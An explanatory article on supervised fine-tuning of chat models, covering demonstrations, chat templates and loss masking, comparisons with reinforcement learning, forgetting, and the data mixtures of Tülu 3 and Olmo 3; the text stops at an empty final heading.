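# Supervised fine-tuning on dialogue: what chat models learn from example conversations and how their replies are judged

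## From predicting text to answering questions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on dialogue turns a language model, which continues text, into a chat model, which replies to the user. Developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on example conversations until its replies resemble those in the examples. Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a textbook chapter, describes SFT as the standard first step of post-training, which is all training after the initial run on general text. Much of the research on SFT is about why so few examples, compared with the text in that initial run, change the model's behaviour so much.

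### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. The model handles each token as a number rather than a string of letters, which is why language models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

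A model turns input into output using its parameters, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or the kings of France is stored in these numbers. It can't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine or gives it a document.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Barolo, a model might give "participants" an 8% chance of following "The study found that", "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

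Pre-training, the initial training run, uses text that already exists. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label it, and the run can cover trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, a model trained only to predict the next token of general text.

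Training a model to predict text does not favour answering a question over writing another one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes samples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. Given a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced four more questions, including how to get out of paying for a car and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. This output is useless as advice but quite reasonable as a continuation, because plenty of web pages consist of one question after another. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 might likewise respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by producing similar phrases.

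A base model that fails to answer a question in one sample may answer it in another. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate the failure, but they did not select among the outputs. In another of their samples, GPT-3 responded to a question about a short computer program by writing four multiple-choice options without answering it, but they report that it answers that question about half the time. Placing a few worked examples before the question (a "few-shot" prompt) makes an answer more likely. Base models were awkward enough to use that two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix.

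### Fine-tuning and demonstrations

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In SFT on dialogue, the data are demonstrations, which are example conversations whose assistant replies the model learns to reproduce token by token. One prompt in the InstructGPT data defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3 continued the prompt with three more definitions, each followed by the same request. In the demonstration, a contractor replied with one sentence about the good luck of running into Margaret and meeting Tom.

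The model still predicts the next token during SFT. The training text is different, and so are the marking of whose turn it is and the choice of which tokens count toward the loss, which the next section covers. A chat model is any model trained after pre-training to reply as an assistant. Some chat models have had only SFT and others have had several further stages, and a lot of confusion in this field comes from not saying which.

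SFT takes far less computing than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that SFT for the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 1/740 of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI inferred that the whole procedure, SFT and later stages together, mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The small amount of computing makes this plausible but does not prove it, and later experiments have tested the idea more directly.

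### From task collections to assistants

Instruction tuning began with tasks rather than conversation. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing research datasets, including translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that described the task in plain words. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the mixture and called the result FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and tested each type on a version of the model trained without it.

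With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on many tasks explained only part of this result. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data and left only inputs and outputs, the model did substantially worse on unseen tasks. Fine-tuning helped little on tests that already amounted to finishing a sentence. It also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. The researchers thought this might be because the training tasks used up all of those models' capacity. If so, the problem was specific to that training recipe rather than to small models in general, since useful chat models well under that size appeared within months.

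InstructGPT, OpenAI's system of 2022, moved from research datasets to the things customers were typing. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts, and SFT on these gave a first chat model. They had written most of the prompts themselves, and the researchers made several training items out of some instructions by varying the examples inside them, so the number of distinct instructions was lower. The replies were short, 38 tokens on average for the contractors' own prompts.
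2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which reply a contractor would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model towards replies that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

In the best-known finding, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. The 13,000 demonstrations account for only part of this gain, because the small model had been through all three training steps. Labellers ranked the models trained with reinforcement learning first, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix, and plain GPT-3 last. The preferred models were not always more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions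 that tempt a model into repeating common falsehoods, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

A less famous comparison in the same paper is more informative about SFT itself. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN dataset, and labellers rated the result below the model trained on the 13,000 demonstrations. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in research datasets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured the demonstrations because its prompts came from the same service as some of theirs, but even with about seventy times as many examples, FLAN did not make up for its poor match to customers' requests.

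Paying contractors remained a barrier for anyone without a large budget. In 2023 academic groups avoided this expense by using replies from OpenAI's models as demonstrations. A model used this way is called a teacher model. This approach produced cheap open chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on Meta's LLaMA by SFT alone. The practice continued, with larger datasets. Manning puts the useful size at around a million prompts, with diminishing returns beyond that, and notes that large synthetic datasets now dominate many tasks.

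### Where SFT stands at the end of 2026

SFT is now usually the first of several post-training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists the typical components of post-training as SFT, a form of preference training, and reinforcement learning. Several recent models also use on-policy distillation.

*Preference training* takes two replies to the same prompt and moves the model towards the one that a person, or another model, liked better. InstructGPT did this with a reward model and reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

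In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and an automatic check determines whether each attempt succeeded. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. The model receives a single score for the whole attempt and has no example answer to copy.

*On-policy distillation* also trains a model on text it has written itself, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The model gets practice recovering from its own mistakes, which demonstrations written by others seldom provide.

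Developers now describe SFT as having a fairly modest role. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses it to teach task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style, and then applies on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a short SFT phase to fix the format of replies and tool calls and to introduce some reasoning behaviour, and relies on reinforcement learning to develop the model's abilities. The order of these stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a second SFT on the best of its own outputs, and then more reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that began with distillation from a teacher and then had short rounds of SFT between periods of reinforcement learning, which had become unstable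 without them.

With so many hands on the model, it is risky to credit a released model's behaviour to its demonstrations. Most companies publish only the finished product, so outsiders cannot check. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and the intermediate versions of their models, and reported scores after each stage. These are some of the figures for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model:

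| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions a program can check) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended replies, scored by a model judge) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

The model had learned most of its ability to follow explicit instructions by the end of SFT. Preference training doubled its replies' score from a model judge, and its mathematics kept improving through the final stage. Factual recall rose at first but ended lower than it was after SFT, so the finished model's weak recall is at least partly due to later training rather than the demonstrations.

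Even the first column reflects more than one set of demonstrations. Olmo 3's developers had already mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the late part of base training, so "base model" is a looser term here than it was for GPT-3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models, reports that the Instruct model's SFT used about 2.2 million examples and started from a version already fine-tuned on some 2.3 million reasoning traces. In a trial with an intermediate version, Ettinger and colleagues found that this earlier round raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. They also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no separate SFT stage.

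The contributions of the stages also don't simply add up. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a 4-billion-parameter model in different ways before distilling into it from the same larger teacher. A brief round of SFT raised the model's accuracy under distillation on mathematics and science tests from 33.6% to 35.4%, and the benefit levelled off after 75 to 150 training steps. Reinforcement learning gave the model a much higher starting accuracy, 38.5%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. These results come from one family of models and a narrow range of subjects, but they show that SFT can matter for how it prepares a model for the next stage, as well as for any score it produces by itself.

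In another sample from InstructGPT, the model was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied in a well-written paragraph that some experts believe the sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and added that hard scientific evidence was lacking. The reply read just like an assistant's, but the model had invented the experts. For any chat model trained on example conversations, we therefore need to ask what the examples taught it and how to tell whether its replies are good.

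## How a conversation becomes a training signal

To apply next-token prediction to dialogue, developers must turn each conversation into a single sequence of tokens and decide which tokens the model should learn to produce.

### The template and the mask

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example conversation. It opens with a system message, an instruction from the developer that the user does not see, telling the assistant to talk like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant replies "Oh just 6.", and the user asks whether it is sure. To complete the demonstration, we can suppose that the assistant then replies "No."

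A chat template is a short program that joins these messages into one sequence. It puts a special marker and the speaker's role before each message and an end-of-turn marker after it. Model families use different markers, so a model should run with the template it was trained on. When someone uses the finished model, the template formats the conversation so far and adds an opening assistant marker. The model then continues the text from there, as a base model would continue any other text.

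During training the model reads the whole sequence, but the loss mask decides which tokens count towards the loss:

| Part of the sequence, in order | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| System marker, pirate instruction, end-of-turn marker | No |
| User marker, helicopter question, end-of-turn marker | No |
| Assistant marker | No |
| First reply and its end-of-turn marker | Depends on the mask |
| User marker, follow-up question, end-of-turn marker | No |
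| Assistant marker | No |
| Second reply and its end-of-turn marker | Yes |

The textbook describes two common masks for longer conversations, one that counts only the final reply and one that counts every assistant reply. The choice matters in this conversation because the first reply, "Oh just 6.", falsely claims that people can eat six helicopters. If only the final reply counts, the false one is just context for the correction, but if both count, the model also learns to produce the false one.

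The end-of-turn marker after a reply has to count toward the training loss because the model learns to stop by predicting it. When a chat model produces this marker, the program ends the reply and waits for the user. A model that never learned to produce it might go on to write the user's next question. In one of the textbook's exercises, readers fine-tune a base model with a billion parameters and watch its output during training. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and stops.

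### The loss

Number the tokens of the sequence x₁, x₂ and so on, and let mₜ be 1 if the mask counts token t and 0 if it does not. The usual loss, called masked cross-entropy, is

L = − Σₜ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

For each token that counts, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, given everything before it. The loss is the average of these numbers. It would be zero if the model had assigned every counted token a probability of 1.

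Suppose only the final reply counts toward the loss, and it consists of three tokens: "No", the full stop and the end-of-turn marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. These add up to 2.30, so the mean loss is about 0.77. The model would get the same loss by giving each token a probability of about 0.46.

Averaging the loss over all tokens favours whatever long replies teach. Suppose one reply has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 190 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The average over all 200 tokens is 1.05, and 95% of those tokens come from the long reply. If we instead average within each conversation and then across the two, we get 1.5. Each conversation now has equal weight, but a token in the short reply counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one. This method isn't correct in general either, because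 it gives a one-word answer as much influence as an essay.

Training code often averages the loss separately over each small group of conversations that fits in memory, so a token's weight depends on which conversations share its group. One remedy is to add up the losses without dividing. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* and reported that it suited their purposes better than averaging.

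### What an update changes

To reduce the loss, the training procedure computes its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. We can see the main effect without following the calculation through the whole network. Before producing probabilities, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. For a single prediction, the derivative of the loss with respect to these scores is

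- p − 1 for the demonstrated token, where p is its probability
- p for every other token, where p is that token's own probability.

Training moves against the gradient, so the demonstrated token's score goes up and all the others go down. In the example, the full stop had a probability of 0.25, so the upward push on its score is 0.75. The push is 0.5 for "No" and only 0.2 for the end-of-turn marker, which already had a probability of 0.8. The procedure carries these pushes back through the network, averages them over a batch of conversations and changes each parameter slightly. Every counted token gets an upward push, but all the predictions share the same parameters, so a step that makes most of these tokens more likely can make a few less likely.

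This calculation depends only on which token the demonstration contains and how much probability the model assigned to it. It does not account for whether the statement is true or whether anything the model learned in pre-training supports it. If the first reply counts toward the loss, the model is trained to produce "6" just as it would be trained to produce a correct number. The update is probably larger than for most correct answers, because the model assigned "6" a lower probability. A demonstration that correctly states an obscure fact has the same effect on a model that did not learn the fact in pre-training, which is one way SFT can encourage fabrication.

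### Packing, learning rate and adapters

Conversations vary in length, but computers process a batch more efficiently when all its sequences are the same length. Developers can pad short sequences with blank tokens, which wastes computation, or pack several conversations into one sequence. A packed sequence normally needs another mask so that the model can't use one conversation as context for predicting the next.

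Packing also affects the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The textbook puts the usual rate for SFT at a tenth to a hundredth of the pre-training rate, because the datasets and batches are smaller and the model is already good. OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, used a peak rate of 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT. Olmo 3 used 0.00005 to 0.00008 in SFT, partly because packing put more useful tokens in each batch. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of the gradient, so training can take larger steps without becoming unstable.

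Larger datasets usually get fewer epochs, or passes through the data. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, used five epochs for about 1,000 examples, two for 52,000 and one for 150,000. More passes over a small dataset give the model more chances to learn the style and to memorise the particular replies.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which takes a lot of memory because the usual optimisers keep two running averages for each parameter they train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million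 numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Storing the frozen parameters at lower precision saves more memory. However, a low-rank addition can't represent every change that full fine-tuning could make. This limitation matters less for changing a model's style than for teaching it a large body of new material.

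### Should the prompt count?

Masking the prompt seems obviously right, as nobody wants an assistant that writes the user's questions. But prompts are also text in the relevant language and subject, and the mask throws away whatever the model could learn by predicting them. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a compromise that gives prompt tokens a weight λₚ and reply tokens a weight λᵣ, each between 0 and 1:

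L = − [λₚ Σ ln p(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ ln p(reply tokens)] / (number of tokens with non-zero weight)

A weight of 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response gives ordinary SFT, and a weight of 1 on both treats the conversation like pre-training text. The researchers tried six values for each weight on three datasets and five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. This produced 525 fine-tuned models, excluding the case where both weights are zero. They scored each model on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation.

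Ordinary SFT did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, and were usually low or moderate for the prompt and moderate or high for the reply. Six of the 15 combinations gained more than 10%, and nearly all the others gained less than 3%.

These figures overstate what a developer should expect, because Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 35 settings using the same tests on which they reported the gain. With that many attempts, some setting will usually beat ordinary SFT by luck. The settings with a prompt weight of zero give a rough idea of how much luck can add. In those settings, changing the reply weight just multiplies the ordinary loss by a constant, which at most alters the size of the training steps. Yet one of them was the best setting for Mistral-7B on the largest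 dataset, with a gain of 1.57%. A better guide may be the 2.44% advantage over ordinary SFT when models trained with the settings already chosen after SFT also went through preference training.

They also found that ordinary SFT made the training prompts less probable than they were under the base model, while the average probability of the demonstrated replies hardly changed in most of the models they examined. So SFT can push up the probability of individual reply tokens without changing the average much. Training on prompts alone improved most scores on the largest dataset, which suggests that some of the benefit of SFT comes from familiarity with the kind of text.

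Evidence on when to count the prompt in the loss is mixed. Two earlier papers that Chatterjee and colleagues summarise found it helpful mainly when replies were short, or short relative to the prompts. In their own experiments, higher prompt weights did better when replies were long relative to prompts, but this correlation rests on only three datasets. Ogundepo and colleagues compared counting the prompt with masking it on school mathematics, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 30,000 synthetic problems in nine languages. Counting the prompt raised average accuracy on five African languages from 29.7% to 31.8%, and they suggest that the extra signal helped the model with the languages. However, masking did better in four of the seven languages compared, including English and French, and they ran each version only once. Masking remains a reasonable default, but counting the prompt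 is worth trying when prompts contain something the model needs to learn.

### The limits of imitation

However we weight the tokens, SFT trains the model to predict each token of a reply from the demonstration's earlier tokens. In use, the model has to continue from tokens it generated itself. If it makes an odd choice early on, the text so far may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes further errors more likely. Even if the chance of an error stayed at 1% per token, the model would complete only about 13% of 200-token replies without one.

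The loss also rewards matching the demonstration rather than being right. If the demonstrated answer is "None", "Zero" counts as an error even if it is also correct. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, one wrong digit may make the final answer wrong but add the loss of only one token among hundreds.

Reinforcement learning (RL) differs on both points. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side, with π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to reply y after prompt x:

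- SFT: − average of ln π(y|x), over replies y from the demonstrations
- RL: − average of A(x, y) ln π(y|x), over replies y from the model itself

The extra factor A, called the advantage, measures how good a reply was compared with other replies to the same prompt. Training makes a reply more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. SFT has no equivalent of a negative A, because it trains the model to copy every demonstration.

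### Does SFT only memorise?

The best-known comparison of the two is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images as well as text. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Starting from the same lightly fine-tuned model, the researchers continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing. The table gives the percentage of card games solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rule:

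| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse in performance after SFT is more striking than the improvement from RL, which was only three or four points in the card game. RL also benefited from letting the model revise its answer after feedback from an automatic checker. When the model had only one attempt in the text version of the game, RL improved performance under the new rule by just half a point. RL also needed SFT first in these experiments. When applied directly to the base model, it failed in every run because the model's output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to reward.

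Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. After SFT on examples that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles when the prompt gave the moves new names. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the model by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still play Sokoban, but it was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the model could reduce its loss without using them.

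Varying the names during training raised success with unfamiliar names from zero to between 84% and 92%. On the original card problem, where the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13, success rose only from 6% to 7%. That problem required the model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers as well as follow a new rule. When the demonstrations also included worked reasoning, success rose to 89%, against 80% for RL. Across both tasks and two models, this combination matched or beat RL on nearly every test. But Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from a model that had already been through RL on the same tasks, so their result shows that SFT can pass on a general skill but does not settle where that skill should come from.

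A similar qualification applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, but RL learned from eight attempts per problem. When they used as many solutions for SFT as there were attempts in RL, about 138,000, SFT did as well as RL or better. The best mixture of solutions was 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model.

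About 98,000 of those 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and adding them improved the results. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain correct steps. They also found that larger datasets covered more of the rarer problem-solving methods, and that models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap for vision-language models by filtering the SFT data.

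The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", is therefore too strong a claim about SFT. It applies when the demonstrations are so few or so uniform that a model can copy them without learning the skill we care about. These experiments also used puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, which is seldom possible in ordinary conversation.

### Does SFT erase more than it needs to?

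A model can also lose old abilities while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used RL or SFT to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Since a badly chosen learning rate could make either method look bad, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. As the new skill improved, performance on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply for mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when they learned science by SFT.

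They argue that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. They measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, comparing the original and fine-tuned models' replies on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever method they used, and 71% for the language models. RL reinforces replies that the model already had some chance of giving, whereas demonstrations from another model may be very unlike anything it would write. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the labels were chosen to be correct but as close as possible to the original model's predictions.

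RL also learns from bad replies, so the researchers tested whether this explained why it preserves old abilities better than SFT. A version of RL that used only correct replies preserved them about as well as the full version, while an offline method that learned from both good and bad replies behaved like SFT. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from training on the model's own current output. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, and found that SFT on replies the model generates anew at the start of each epoch provides much of the benefit with less computation. Replies generated once, before training began, did not prevent severe forgetting.

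Later results have weakened the claim that distance predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six training runs for each model and task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of SFT and RL often used old or narrow tasks, which models might easily retain because they had seen similar material in pre-training. They trained vision-language models on five tasks from 2025 in sequence, including navigation, geometry and medical questions, and found that both SFT and RL caused substantial forgetting. According to their theory, keeping the model's behaviour stable on the new task protects its behaviour on old tasks only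 if the new and old tasks are similar, so distance measured on the new task could be misleading.

Developers who have only fixed demonstrations can protect existing behaviour most simply by mixing in examples of what the model should retain. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, but if a fraction λ of the training data consists of old examples, the old behaviour keeps a share of exactly λ.

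## Where the training conversations come from and which ones help

SFT trains a model to copy its demonstrations, whether good or bad, so collecting them is much of the work. Developers get them from people who write replies, from teacher models and from logs of real use. Large datasets usually combine all three.

### People, teachers and logs

Volunteers wrote both the user and assistant turns in OpenAssistant, a corpus released in 2023. Text like this has ordinary human phrasing and varies a lot between writers. It also contains the volunteers' mistakes, and some of their correct statements will be about things the model never learned. Writing takes time, so corpora written by people stay small. No Robots, written by expert annotators, has only 9,500 examples.

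Teacher models can produce training conversations faster than people can. To make Alpaca, a team at Stanford started with 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model generate and answer similar ones, producing 52,000 demonstrations. The method came from Self-Instruct, which had earlier used GPT-3 to generate its own training tasks. UltraChat extended the idea to longer conversations by having one model play the user and another the assistant. A teacher's replies are fluent and consistently formatted, which makes them easy to imitate. But the model trained on them also learns the teacher's errors, and a small model picks up a teacher's style more readily than its accuracy.

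Teacher models also tend to produce repetitive examples. For Tülu 3, a training recipe released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI addressed this by having GPT-4o write for a different persona each time, such as a machine-learning researcher who works on neural networks. It used about 250,000 personas to produce math problems, programming problems and requests with exact constraints.

Logs help because they show what people actually ask, which neither volunteers nor models are very good at guessing. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Those users never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, so the Tülu 3 team left ShareGPT out of its training data. The team used WildChat instead, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who consented to the release of their chats. People wrote the prompts in these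 logs, but the replies come from whatever model was running at the time, so WildChat is partly a teacher dataset too.

Real prompts have their own faults. Some ask a text model for pictures, and others just say hello. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared preference data for Olmo 3, they capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts and said that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

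The Tülu 3 team measured what some of these sources contribute by removing them one at a time and retraining an 8-billion-parameter model. The WildChat logs mostly improved general chat. Without them, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended replies, fell from 12.4 to 7.5, while its mathematics scores hardly moved. The synthetic persona data mostly improved the skills it targeted. Without it, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6, and the AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

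Long conversations have faults that single exchanges don't. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) had GPT-4o rate the replies in 1,000 examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from a corpus of customer-service conversations about banking. The banking replies scored lower for helpfulness, relevance and clarity. In the banking conversations, the researchers saw later turns drift away from what the user wanted, conversations trail off into small talk, and replies offer general advice when the user had asked for steps. The two corpora differ in subject as well as length, so the lower ratings may not be due to the extra turns. But a model trained on these conversations will learn their faults.

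### The Olmo 3 mixture

The best-documented current recipe is the one for Olmo 3 Instruct, which has 2,152,112 examples. It is still in use: the developers of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a later model from the same institute with a different architecture, reused the data unchanged. Tülu 3 was its forerunner, with 939,344 examples. Grouping the published counts by task gives these shares:

| Task | Tülu 3 (%) | Olmo 3 Instruct (%) |
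|---|---|---|
| General chat | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 0 | 21.9 |
| Programming | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Mathematics | 35.6 | 12.5 |
| Tool use | 0 | 10.6 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Science | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Languages other than English | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| FLAN, tables and fixed replies | 10.1 | 4.4 |

Both recipes have about 110,000 safety examples, 100,000 multilingual ones and 90,000 from FLAN. These three groups make up a smaller share of the new mixture only because the rest of it grew. The biggest addition was about 470,000 puzzles and reasoning problems. WildChat tripled, from 100,000 examples to 302,406. OpenAssistant stayed at 7,132, a third of one per cent of the new mixture, which no longer includes No Robots.

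Most of the prompts came from existing public collections, but Ettinger and colleagues replaced replies from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with replies from GPT-4.1. They also removed the worked reasoning from about 99,000 science answers, because the Instruct model is meant to answer without a long preamble.

The developers had to build the tool-use examples from scratch. In about 29,000 of them, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5 answered questions using real tools for searching the web or scientific papers. These examples show what real tools return, including errors, but the scientific part covers just eight functions. To add variety, the developers had language models invent another 200,000 interactions by playing the user, the assistant and the tools. These interactions cover 42,600 functions, and some show the assistant refusing when it lacks the information or the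 tool it needs.

The developers then removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, heavy repetition, or mentions of other AI companies. Without that last filter, a model trained on ChatGPT's replies may introduce itself as ChatGPT. They also ran programs against test cases and used automatic checks to confirm that replies obeyed the constraints in the prompt. Finally, they sorted conversations by topic and cut back on those of no use to this model, including requests for images and excess greetings. None of these filters checks whether ordinary factual statements in chat replies are true.

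Ettinger and colleagues then removed test questions from the training data. If a benchmark's questions are in that data, a high score may only show that the model remembers them. They compared the data with their tests using runs of eight consecutive tokens, called 8-grams, and treated an example as a match if it contained at least half of a test question's 8-grams. They made exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which often match even when the example doesn't contain the test question.

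The Tülu 3 team had used the same kind of matching and removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics collection, because it overlapped with the MATH test, and 5.4% of their WildChat data because it overlapped with safety tests. Average scores dropped slightly after these removals. An 8-gram check still misses thoroughly reworded questions.

To decide on the proportions, the Olmo 3 developers fine-tuned the earlier OLMo 2 on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then repeated the run with up to 100,000 more of a single kind. Some of the results:

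| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 5.8 | 61.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| With more WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 |
| With more exact instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| With more mathematics | 5.4 | 54.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| With more programming | 5.8 | 57.3 | 6.9 | 26.8 |
| With more safety | 6.8 | 56.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |

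Each kind of data helped most on the test that resembles it, and often lowered scores on other tests. Adding one kind also reduces the share of the others, so the losses may come from a smaller proportion of programming examples rather than from harm done by the new ones. WildChat gave the best average over the eight tests, 30.9 against 29.0 for the base mixture, but nearly all of that gain came from AlpacaEval.

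### Larger recipes in 2026

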